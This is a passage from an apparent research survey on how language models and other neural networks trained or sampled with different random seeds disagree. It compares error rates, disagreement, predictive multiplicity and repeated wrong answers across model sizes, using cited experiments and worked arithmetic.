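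High accuracy limits how much a model's predictions can vary, so Zhong and colleagues also compared items with the same bias. On MNLI, larger models still had lower pretraining variance at every level of bias. On two other tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and spotting duplicate questions, LARGE generally had less pretraining variance than BASE, but the order of the other sizes changed with the task and the loss function. Fine-tuning variance increased with size more generally.

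Larger models also made some consistent errors that smaller ones did not. To find them, Zhong and colleagues looked for items on which instance accuracy dropped from MINI to LARGE. Some of these drops are noise, so they built a control by mixing five small and five large pretrained models into each of two groups, so that any difference between the groups would be due to chance. In the strictest version of the test, they combined the five fine-tunings of each pretrained model into one prediction. Accuracy dropped by at least 40 percentage points on 4.2% of MNLI items, compared with 0.3% in the control, so LARGE was truly worse on at least about 4% of items. On 0.48% of items, all ten MINI predictions were right and all ten LARGE predictions were wrong.

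Bad labels explain some of these cases. The first author judged 66% of the MNLI labels clearly correct on items with a fall of at least 90 points, compared with 86% on other items. But even after an adjustment for wrong labels, there were more items with such large falls than chance would produce. The correctly labelled ones showed no obvious pattern.

### Ten seeds at five sizes

Newer language models predict the next token and can answer multiple-choice questions without fine-tuning, so researchers can directly compare models pretrained from different seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest public collection. It extends Pythia, an existing family of research models, to ten seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Among earlier collections, MultiBERTs has 25 BERT models of a single size, and a 2021 set of GPT-2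 runs covers two sizes.

Each PolyPythias run trains for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or 300 billion tokens in total. The seed changes the starting weights and how the software shuffles documents and packs them into training sequences. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds by calculating Cohen's kappa between each model's multiple-choice answers and those of the seed 0 model of the same size. This kappa compares which options the models chose, not only whether they were right.

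On two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and SciQ, kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until the end of training. Van der Wal and colleagues give these values for the five sizes together and describe no trend with size, although the larger models were more accurate. On four harder benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, LogiQA, WSC and WinoGrande), models of all sizes scored no better than chance, so accuracy on those benchmarks doesn't distinguish the sizes.

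We can infer little about errors from a kappa of 0.5 alone. Suppose ten seeds all know the answers to the same half of a set of four-option questions and guess independently on the rest. On average, two of them agree on 50% + 50% × 0.25 = 62.5% of questions. Chance agreement is 25%, so kappa is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5, even though all their errors are independent guesses. Seeds that shared many wrong answers could have the same kappa.

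The early peak probably involves shared errors. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that around step 1,000 all the models choose the same incorrect default answer. A model's answers at that point still differ greatly from its final ones, so it is unlikely that the models agree because they have already learned the material. If this is right, errors were most consistent when the models had learned very little.

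Two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, had sudden jumps in training loss and finished with unusually low accuracy (seeds 3 and 4). No run at the smaller sizes did. Ten runs per size are too few to show that larger models are generally less stable, but failed runs are a source of disagreement that theories of smooth training leave out.

### How models can improve and still move apart

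Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied the same models with a finer measure, using five of the ten seeds. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the probabilities that models from two seeds assign to every possible next token, and averaged the result over 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They found four phases.

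Until about step 16, the models give every token nearly the same probability, so the divergence between seeds is small and hardly changes. Between steps 16 and 256, the models learn how common each token is but do not yet use context, and they become much more alike across seeds. They then begin to use context, and from step 256 to about 2,000 they diverge sharply. After that, they slowly become more alike again. This last phase begins at about the time the models get better at using distant context. Researchers associate that ability with induction heads, which are components that continue patterns from earlier in the text.

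Larger models reconverged faster in the last phase. The smallest models barely reconverged and finished training about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues saw broadly the same phases on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. MultiBERTs showed the last two phases, but no checkpoints exist for them between the start and step 20,000.

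Meanwhile, the models' average loss on held-out text kept falling, so each seed was getting closer to the true distribution of text even as the seeds moved away from each other. To see how this can happen, suppose two seeds complete the sentence "The planet with the shortest day is", where the correct continuation is Jupiter. The probabilities are for Jupiter, Mercury, Venus and Earth, in that order.

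| Stage | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Loss of each seed | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 0 |
| Middle | 50%, 40%, 5%, 5% | 50%, 5%, 40%, 5% | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Late | 90%, 8%, 1%, 1% | 90%, 1%, 8%, 1% | 0.11 | 0.15 |

By the middle stage, both models have learned that Jupiter is likely, but one has also learned to favor Mercury and the other Venus. Further training removes most of both mistakes, and the models become similar again. If both matched the true distribution perfectly, their predictions would be identical. Larger models may therefore reconverge partly because their loss is lower, so their reconvergence doesn't establish that their remaining errors are more alike.

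The example also shows why kappa and divergence can lead to different conclusions. In the middle row, divergence is at its highest, yet both seeds rank Jupiter first, so their chosen answers would agree perfectly. In the first row, divergence is zero, but in a real network tiny random differences would break the tie, and the chosen answers would match only by chance. Fehlauer and colleagues similarly note that two untrained models can have nearly identical probabilities that are almost uncorrelated.

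In the real models, kappa was still near its peak at step 1,000, although the divergence had been growing since step 256. After step 10,000, kappa stayed level while the divergence kept shrinking in the larger models. These models' probabilities could become more similar without much change in which answer each model ranked first. Kappa is also measured on science questions, while the divergence is measured on running text, most of which does not resemble those questions.

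By the end of training, models from different seeds gave similar probabilities to common words and function words, such as "the" and "of". Their probabilities for nouns, verbs and adjectives varied more, and for rare tokens they differed more than at the start of training. Answers to questions about obscure facts often depend on rare tokens, so averages over running text may make models look more consistent than they would be on factual questions.

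### More training or more parameters

PolyPythias trained every model size on the same amount of text, so training and size can be examined separately. For a fixed size, more training first made the seeds more alike, then less alike and then, in the larger models, more alike again. When sizes were compared at the same training step, size made little difference early on, but late in training the seeds of larger models were more alike. The learning rate also varied with size, but Fehlauer and colleagues note that the three smallest sizes shared a learning rate and still differed in convergence. Their five seeds included seed 3, one of the two outliers at 410 million parameters. It appears in four of the ten pairs, so the advantage of the largest models might have been greater without it.

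Besides learning, the learning rate schedule could also cause the slow reconvergence. The learning rate rises at the start of training and begins to fall around step 2,000, when the models trained from different seeds stop diverging. Smaller updates could then help them reconverge. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the early rise in the learning rate may have affected the phases they observed. Separating the effects of the schedule from those of learning would require runs with other schedules.

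At the same step, a 410-million-parameter model has seen as much text as a 14-million-parameter one but used about 29 times as much compute. By about step 4,900, soon after reconvergence begins, it has used as much compute as the smaller model uses in its entire training run. The advantage of larger models at the end of training is therefore a combined effect of more parameters and more compute, with the number of tokens held constant.

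Under the commonly recommended 20 tokens per parameter, models of different sizes would also stop in different phases. The 14-million-parameter model would stop near step 130, while its seeds were still becoming more alike. The 70- and 160-million-parameter models would stop at about steps 670 and 1,500, while their seeds were becoming less alike. The 410-million-parameter model would stop at about step 3,900, early in the slow reconvergence. Comparing the models at these points could show agreement between seeds falling with size over part of the range, even though larger models agree more after long training. The phases might shift in runs planned to be that short, because the learning rate would follow a different schedule. Still, a trend across models trained by such a rule could come from the phase in which each model stopped rather than from its parameter count.

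### Similar scores, different answers

For most repeated runs of larger models, only benchmark scores are available. Two runs can have almost identical scores but get different items right. For a given size of BERT, accuracy on MNLI had a standard deviation across runs of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, yet two runs with different seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning differed in correctness on 10 to 11% of items. Their accuracies were similar because these differences mostly cancel. If two runs differ on 1,000 of 10,000 items and each difference is equally likely to favor either run, the net gap is typically about √1,000 ≈ 32 items, or 0.3 percentage points.

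This also makes single comparisons between sizes misleading. When Zhong and colleagues compared one BERT-LARGE with one BERT-BASE, the larger model was worse on 4.5% of items and better on 7%. But two BASE models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8%. The seed could therefore account for most of the items on which the larger model appeared worse.

Training loss behaves in the same way. Kim, Kotha and colleagues measured it in five runs per condition for their 300-million-parameter models. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did and 0.0072 when only the order did. Five runs are too few to rank the conditions, but either source alone seems to produce most of the variation. Averaging many such models would lower the loss by an estimated 0.23, about 28 times the standard deviation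 between runs, so the models are almost equally good but must differ considerably in their individual predictions.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran the largest public experiment of this kind. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. Only the starting weights differed; the data order was the same for all ten. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with about 10,000 questions, the models averaged 70.1%, and the standard deviation across models, averaged over training, was 0.21 points. On COPA, which has 100 questions, that standard deviation was 2.15 points. On the three benchmarks whose scores they plotted over time, the spread stayed roughly constant as accuracy rose. They did not report how often two models gave the same answer.

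The scores do allow a rough estimate of agreement. Let s be the standard deviation of the score across seeds and e the ordinary sampling error for a test of that length, √(q(1 − q)/N), where q is the accuracy and N the number of questions. If seeds gain and lose different questions independently of one another, then kappa between two seeds, on right or wrong, is

κ = 1 − s²/e²

For HellaSwag, s is 0.21 and e is about 0.47, so κ is about 0.8. The same calculation gives about 0.84 for PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and 0.67 for ARC-Challenge. Models with 7 billion parameters trained from different seeds therefore seem to fail mostly the same multiple-choice questions, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer.

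However, the formula fails on other benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, s is 0.87 and e is only 0.55, which gives an impossible negative value. Many questions must switch between right and wrong together from seed to seed, perhaps because only some runs learn a skill that a whole group of questions requires. Where this effect is milder, the formula still underestimates agreement. The experiment used only one model size, so it can't show a trend with size. Its estimates also aren't comparable with the kappa of 0.5 in PolyPythias, which came from other questions and compared the chosen options.

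Some benchmarks give no useful information at this scale. After 210 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter models were still at chance on the standard version of MMLU, averaging 25.9% on four-option questions. When Madaan and colleagues scored the text of each option instead of its letter, the average rose to 37.5% and the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points.

Smaller models can seem to vary more only because researchers describe the variation differently. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that random starting weights or data order can change accuracy by 2 to 4% in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on ARC-Challenge. The highest and lowest of ten normally distributed scores typically lie about three standard deviations apart, so this standard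 deviation would produce a range of about 2.5 points. The two results are compatible, and they don't show that variation shrinks with size.

Models trained from different seeds can have similar average scores but differ more on specific kinds of question. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model from three seeds on 21 billion tokens each, varying both starting weights and data order. Averaged across four categories covering ten benchmarks, the three models scored 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%. On BLiMP they scored 79.7%, 80.2% and 81.3%. Scores varied more on the BLiMP items about words such as "any" and "ever", which fit only in certain sentences (58.5% to 66.5%), and on those about quantifiers (72.4% to 79.3%). The model that did worst on the first group did nearly as well as the best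 on the second. These scores are averaged over many questions and six checkpoints in the second half of training, so the models could disagree more on individual sentences.

### Why the repeated runs stay small

The public evidence thus stops at 7 billion parameters, and at that size only the scores are available. Leading models are far larger, and Yamaguchi and colleagues note that pretraining now often uses tens of trillions of tokens. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, each of the ten 7-billion-parameter runs used about 9 × 10²¹ operations. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations for each seed, roughly 2,700 times as many.

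Small laboratories cannot afford to repeat every run even at a few billion parameters. One 3-billion-parameter run took Yamaguchi and colleagues almost three days on 16 A100 processors, or about 1,136 processor-hours. They repeated only the two configurations that mattered most to their conclusions and ran the others once. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, but used the same seed and data stream by default. They used their compute to test many learning rates and batch sizes instead, and fitted a smooth curve through the results to handle random variation in the loss. This is sensible for a developer choosing training settings, because another seed mostly produces a model of about the same quality.

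The larger models also had much less training relative to their size. The 410-million-parameter PolyPythias were trained on about 730 tokens per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter models on 30, and the 3-billion-parameter models on 7. Comparing these experiments by parameter count would therefore mix the effect of size with the effects of fewer tokens per parameter and different data and benchmarks.

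A useful experiment could use fewer than ten seeds per size. With two pretrained models each of BERT-MINI and BERT-LARGE, Zhong and colleagues' method could show that the larger model was worse on at least 1.9% of items, and with ten of each this lower bound rose to 4.0%. The experiment would, however, require each model's answers to individual questions. Zhong and colleagues released theirs, but the checkpoints of the ten 7-billion-parameter models are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which questions those models missed or whether they chose the same wrong answers.

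## Equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases

Two models with the same accuracy can give the same patient different diagnoses. Researchers usually study this effect, called predictive multiplicity, by retraining the same model from different seeds. The retrained copies tend to disagree less as their accuracy rises, so copies of larger models often disagree less. This doesn't establish that they share a larger fraction of their remaining errors, and few experiments have tested that directly.

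### How far equally good models can conflict

The models that perform almost equally well on a task form its Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) define it as all models of a given type whose loss is below a chosen limit. Nobody can list every such neural network, so experimenters sample the set, often by retraining the model.

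Suppose two classifiers each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. If they share k errors, they disagree on 20 − 2k cases. Two models with 90% accuracy can therefore disagree on anywhere from 0% of cases, if they make the same errors, to 20%, if they have no errors in common.

Two common measures compare a set of equally accurate models with a baseline model. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single competitor conflicts with the baseline. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one competitor does. If ten models, including the baseline, are each wrong on a separate 10 of 100 cases, every competitor conflicts with the baseline on 20 cases, so discrepancy is 20%. Ambiguity is 100%, because at least one competitor conflicts with the baseline on every case. Ambiguity can only stay the same or rise as experimenters sample more models, which makes it hard to compare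 between studies.

Predictive churn applies the same idea to updates. It is the share of cases on which a new version of a model predicts differently from the old one. Replacing a 90% accurate yes-or-no classifier with a 92% accurate one changes between 2% and 18% of predictions. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Agreement via Anchoring* that changes that don't improve accuracy can disrupt systems built around the old model.

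Disagreement between models can also help to remove errors. Suppose one model gives a group of people an average risk of 70% and another gives them 40%. At least one must be wrong about the group's actual rate. Behzad and colleagues tested an algorithm that repeatedly finds such groups and corrects a model whose average is wrong. On five data sets common in fairness research, the models' predictions became almost identical, and in theory each correction lowers a model's squared error. However, the algorithm cannot find an error this way if both models share it, because they don't disagree.

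### Why disagreement often matches the error rate

Two networks that each have an error rate of E can disagree on any share of cases from 0 to 2E. In practice, the disagreement rate is often close to E. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) showed this for pairs of image classifiers trained on the same data with different starting weights or data order. Across many settings, including different widths and depths, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

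Their explanation depends on calibration. If we retrain a network many times, we can treat the share of networks that choose each label as a probability. This ensemble is well calibrated if the shares match the true frequencies. For example, among images that 70% of the networks label as cats, 70% should be cats.

If the other 30% of networks label such images as dogs, two randomly chosen networks disagree on an image with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. Among 100 such images, 30% of networks are wrong on each of the 70 cats, which gives 21 expected errors per network, and 70% are wrong on each of the 30 dogs, which gives another 21. The error rate is therefore also 42%. The two rates match because, in a well-calibrated ensemble, the correct label is statistically like the answer of one more network. The same argument works for any share q, since both rates equal 2q(1 − q), and Jiang and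 colleagues extend it to more than two labels.

The disagreement rate and the error rate match only on average. In the example, networks disagree on 42% of draws for every image, but they are wrong 30% of the time on the cats and 70% on the dogs.

The equality fails when the networks are poorly calibrated. For example, if every retrained network labels a particular kind of dog as a cat, disagreement on those images is zero and the error rate is 100%. Jiang and colleagues proved that the gap between expected disagreement and expected error cannot exceed a certain measure of miscalibration. But Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that measuring miscalibration on new data requires the correct labels. They also found that calibration worsens as the members of an ensemble disagree more. When Jiang and colleagues trained networks on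 one style of picture, such as photographs, and tested them on another, such as sketches, the equality held for some combinations of styles but not others.

### From disagreement to repeated errors

If disagreement tracks error, a larger and more accurate model will disagree less with its retrained copies. To learn whether its errors recur, one has to divide the disagreement rate D by the error rate E. In a yes-or-no task, two networks disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so the chance that a second network repeats an error is

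1 − D / (2E)

Suppose a small model has 20% error and 20% disagreement, so half of its errors recur. A larger model has 10% error. If its disagreement is 10%, half of its errors still recur. If its disagreement is 4%, 80% recur, and if it is 16%, only 20% do. Disagreement is lower than the small model's in all three cases, but errors are equally consistent at 10% disagreement, more consistent at 4% and less consistent at 16%.

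If the disagreement rate exactly equaled the error rate, the recurrence rate on yes-or-no tasks would therefore be one half, whatever the accuracy. With more labels, two networks can both be wrong and still disagree, so at most half of the errors would recur as the same wrong answer. The Brier version of the variance share, D/(2E), would also be 50% at every model size.

Small departures from the equality therefore show how consistent the errors are. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, networks made slightly more consistent errors when they shared a training set. The 100 networks trained on the same 10,000 images from different starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images, giving a variance share of about 46%. When the training images also differed, error was 33.6%, disagreement was 34.8%, and the variance share was about 52%.

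Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, found that the ratio D/E fell from above 1 to below 1, sometimes sharply, when models became large enough to fit their training data perfectly. This held across several kinds of model, though ensembles of decision trees were an exception. In a yes-or-no task, such a fall means that the share of errors that recur from one model to another rises above one half. The finding supports a link between size and consistent errors around that threshold, but it does not establish that the trend continues among models well above it.

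The same ratio limits how much voting can help. Under a mild condition that Theisen and colleagues found to hold in practice, a majority vote reduces the error rate by at most a fraction D/E. If the ratio is 0.3, voting removes at most 30% of the errors.

Eaton and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect more agreement in larger networks, even if they are inaccurate. Their argument concerns numerical predictions and squared error, with D now standing for the mean squared difference between two models. It has three steps:

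1. Averaging two models gives an error that is D/4 lower than the mean of their separate errors.
2. Two networks with n neurons each, placed side by side, form a network with 2n neurons that can output this average.
3. If both networks are about as good as any network of their size can be, the average cannot beat the best network with 2n neurons. Hence D ≤ 4(Rₙ − R₂ₙ), where Rₙ is the lowest error possible with n neurons.

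If doubling a network's size lowers the best possible error from 0.20 to 0.19, then D is at most 0.04. The variance is half of D, so it makes up at most 10% of the error. If the error levels off above zero as networks grow, the variance must approach zero, and all the remaining error is common to the retrained networks. Some of that error may be noise in the data that no model could predict.

The assumption of near-optimal training is hard to meet, though. Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained language models repeatedly on a small amount of text and estimated that averaging would help even if the models were infinitely large, which suggests that their training was not near-optimal.

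### Independent errors can still recur

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that well-trained image classifiers make "approximately independent errors". This means that, over many training runs, knowing whether a network misses one image is almost no help in predicting whether it misses another. It does not mean that two runs miss unrelated images.

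Jordan trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times, with a different seed and 64 passes over the data each time. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If these outcomes were independent, both images would be classified correctly in 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%. The same assumption gives a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.145 percentage points, close to the measured 0.149. Seeds that did well on half of the test images had almost no advantage on the other half. The seed affected which images a network missed but hardly changed its underlying accuracy.

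The same figures imply that most errors recur from run to run. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that miss image i. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of the test score is the average of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) divided by the number of images. With 10,000 images and a standard deviation of 0.145 points, that average is about 2.1%. The mean error rate is 5.6%, so two runs both miss an image about 5.6 − 2.1 = 3.5% of the time. A second run therefore also misses about 62% of the images the first one missed, though not always with the same wrong label. If all images were equally hard, the figure would be only 5.6%, so some images are much harder than others for every run.

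Independence did not hold after short training. With four passes over the data, scores varied by 0.56 points instead of the 0.22 that independence predicts, because some networks were better than others overall. The underlying accuracy also varied more between seeds when Jordan tested ImageNet classifiers on images unlike their training data, such as sketches.

### A capacity test on medical images

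Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) directly compared models of different sizes in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 50 copies of each model on each of five kinds of medical image. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Even so, at least two copies disagreed on anywhere from 1.2% of images, for one model trained on blood cell images, to 50%, for one trained on breast ultrasounds.

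For the size comparison, they used two versions of the EfficientNet image classifier, with 5.3 million and 19.5 million parameters.

| Images | Accuracy, smaller model | Accuracy, larger model | Change in share of images on which all 50 copies agree (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 |
| OCT scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 |
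| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 |

Agreement rose clearly only where accuracy did. Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that extra capacity reduces multiplicity by improving accuracy and otherwise has little effect. This contradicts predictions in earlier work they cite that more complex models would disagree more. Their result fits the link between disagreement and error, but it covers all predictions, right and wrong, so it does not measure how likely an error is to recur at each model size. The breast ultrasound result also rests on only 156 test images.

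On the chest X-rays, accuracy and overall agreement barely changed with model size, but 5.2% of images switched between full agreement and some disagreement. A hospital that moved to the larger model would get predictions that were about as stable overall, but some patients with stable predictions would now have unstable ones, and vice versa.

Lockfisch and colleagues also tested ensembles that give a prediction only if all their members agree and otherwise refer the case to a doctor. This usually made the predictions more accurate and more stable. But on the X-rays, some wrong predictions remained because every member made the same mistake. If larger models' errors were more consistent, requiring agreement would catch a smaller share of them.

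### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it more often. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model similar to BERT, with five random seeds on each of 13 tasks. For every pair of seeds, they measured how often the two models gave the same answer and how often both were right. The difference is the share of cases on which both gave the same wrong answer. Dividing that share by the error rate gives the chance that one model repeats the other's error. The table shows this chance for five tasks with two possible answers.

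| Task | Error rate | Disagreement between seeds | Chance that an error recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 15.0% | 5.2% | 83% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 5.5% | 3.2% | 71% |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | 31.6% | 20.9% | 67% |
| MultiRC (is a proposed answer about a text correct?) | 21.0% | 23.8% | 43% |
| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 26.8% | 32.4% | 40% |

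On BoolQ, disagreement is only about a third of the error rate, whereas Jiang and colleagues found the two to be equal for image classifiers. All five models started from the same pretrained weights, which probably gave them many errors in common. On MultiRC and COPA, accuracy varied between seeds by a standard deviation of more than 12 points. Some runs apparently failed, and a failed run disagrees with a successful one on many cases. The recurrence rate differs so much between tasks that comparing model sizes on one or two tasks could easily mislead. Zhou and colleagues tested only one model size.

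Failed runs may be more common in larger models. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and the larger BERT-large 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. After Jordan removed the variation caused by the limited number of test questions, the figures were 0.21 and 2.08. The random seed therefore affected the underlying quality of the BERT-large models much more than that of the BERT-base models, which hardly varied. Zhong and colleagues also found that fine-tuning variance grows with BERT's size. But Jordan cites earlier suggestions for stabilising BERT-large, such as longer training with smaller steps, so the instability may come partly from the training settings.

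These BERT experiments are among the few direct tests of multiplicity against language model size. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) adds indirect evidence from text classifiers with fewer than a billion parameters. Models closer in size were slightly more likely to give matching predictions. The effect size was about 46% on all three data sets, where 50% would mean no relationship. Models of similar size also tend to have similar accuracy, which could explain the effect. Because the paper looked at the difference in size between two models, it does not show whether two large models agree more than two small ones.

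Much larger models can also vary between fine-tuning runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek. The model has about 36 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them for each token. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a test of 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of training data or method that the team measured. The evidence still supported one effect, of 6.9 points, because the team estimated it from 15 separately trained models.

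Three runs give only a rough estimate of the normal variation. The standard deviation was 4.4 points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 27.7), and one bad run caused most of the variation. That run failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Its score on logic questions fell from about 55% to 35.6%.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trace such swings in logic scores to a change in the model's default answer. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model labelled many of them "unknown" instead. Its results on the other two kinds of statement did not change. These errors appeared together across a whole class of questions, unlike the errors of Jordan's image classifiers.

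## Wrong answers that a model repeats when asked again

Resampling needs no retraining, so researchers can run it on models with 70 billion parameters or more. In most of these experiments, repeated errors make up a larger share of mistakes in larger models than in smaller ones. Whether larger models also make more repeated errors in total depends on the temperature, the questions and the model family.

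### Scattered errors shrink faster than repeated ones

Tan and colleagues counted repeated errors in five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. All nine had undergone instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. They answered science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA in their own words. Llama-3.1-70B graded each answer against the reference answer, and a manual check of 300 of these grades found one mistake.

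Tan and colleagues count an error as repeated only if the temperature-0 answer and all 15 samples match. By this rule, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of repeated errors stayed about level or rose slightly. They report these counts only in charts.

If a larger model makes fewer inconsistent errors but the same number of repeated ones, repeated errors become a larger share of the total. Suppose a small model makes 100 repeated and 300 inconsistent errors on 1,000 questions, and a large model makes 100 repeated and 50 inconsistent ones. Repeated errors rise from 25% to 67% of all errors. A user of the large model is no more likely to get a repeated error, but any error they get is much more likely to recur when they ask again.

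The two models may also repeat errors on different questions, even though they have the same number of repeated errors. The large model may correctly answer some questions on which the small model repeated an error, and repeat a wrong answer on others where the small model's answers varied.

### What the temperature does to the count

Tan and colleagues used a low temperature, 0.5, which makes the 15 samples more likely to match. Suppose a model has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and assigns the wrong one a higher probability. The table shows how likely all 15 samples are to give the wrong answer.

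| Probability of the wrong answer at temperature 1 | All 15 samples wrong at temperature 1 | All 15 samples wrong at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 3.5% | 40% |
| 90% | 21% | 83% |
| 95% | 46% | 96% |

If a larger model raises the probability of a wrong answer from 80% to 90%, the chance that the error counts as repeated at temperature 0.5 doubles. Some of the stability in Tan and colleagues' count could therefore come from inconsistent errors becoming just consistent enough to pass the test. *HACK* (2025) confirms the direction of the temperature effect, reporting that Mistral models produced more high-certainty errors at temperature 0.5 than at 1.

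A higher temperature might change how the rate of repeated errors varies with model size, as well as the rate itself. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined wrong answers from nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of these answers, the model had assigned the correct answer a probability of at least 20% at the decisive point in the text, and this share rose with size in both families. By the arithmetic above, such an error has at most about a 40% chance of counting as repeated at temperature 0.5, and almost no chance at temperature 1.

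### Ten repetitions at three temperatures

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature and asked each multiple-choice question ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same letter at least nine times. On MMLU-Redux, a re-checked version of MMLU, most small models (2 to 8 billion parameters) answered 50% to 80% of questions consistently at temperature 0.3. Three medium-sized models (50 to 80 billion) did so on 96% to 99%.

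Those percentages combine right and wrong answers, but Pinhanez and colleagues report how many questions each model got wrong consistently and inconsistently. They count a question answered inconsistently as wrong if the correct option was not among the most common answers. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Temperature | Consistently wrong | Inconsistently wrong | Consistent share of wrong questions |
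|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.3 | 22% | 14% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 18% | 1% | 95% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.0 | 7% | 29% | 19% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 16% | 4% | 80% |
| Granite 3.1 2B base | 0.3 | 7% | 44% | 14% |
| Granite 3.1 8B base | 0.3 | 18% | 24% | 43% |

The larger Llama model makes fewer repeated errors than the smaller one at temperature 0.3, but more than twice as many at 1.0. The smaller model favors its answers so weakly that, with the more random sampling at 1.0, it stops repeating most of the errors it repeated at 0.3, while the larger model still repeats most of its own. At both temperatures, repeated errors make up a greater share of the larger model's errors.

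On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, the trend goes the other way, though the only size comparisons are within IBM's Granite family. From the 2-billion-parameter to the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.1 base model, the share of questions answered consistently wrong fell from 39% to 29% at temperature 0.3, and these questions fell from 54% to 44% of all those answered wrong. Both figures also fell between the instruction-tuned versions. The 2-billion-parameter models scored under 30% on these five-option questions, where guessing gives 20%. A model with little medical knowledge may favor one answer letter, which would produce consistent errors unrelated to the medical content.

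Instruction tuning can matter as much as size. At temperature 0.3, Llama-3-8B answered 53% of the MMLU-Redux questions consistently without instruction tuning and 79% with it. Comparing a small base model with a large tuned one therefore mixes the effects of size and tuning.

### Newer models

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used a higher temperature and more samples. The data came from 53 participants in a graduate course, who drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1 from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI has not published their sizes, but the names GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 suggest an order from smallest to largest. One benchmark was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

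Calculated from Ding's figures, the share of wrong majority answers with at least 80% agreement among the samples was 42% for nano and 59% for mini on one set of GPQA questions. On another set, it was 46% for mini and 71% for the full model. The full model was no more accurate than mini on the second set (48% against 52%), so it also made more high-agreement errors in total. On 28% of questions, every participant who tested the full model found it confidently wrong, compared with 11 to 15% for mini and 9% for nano.

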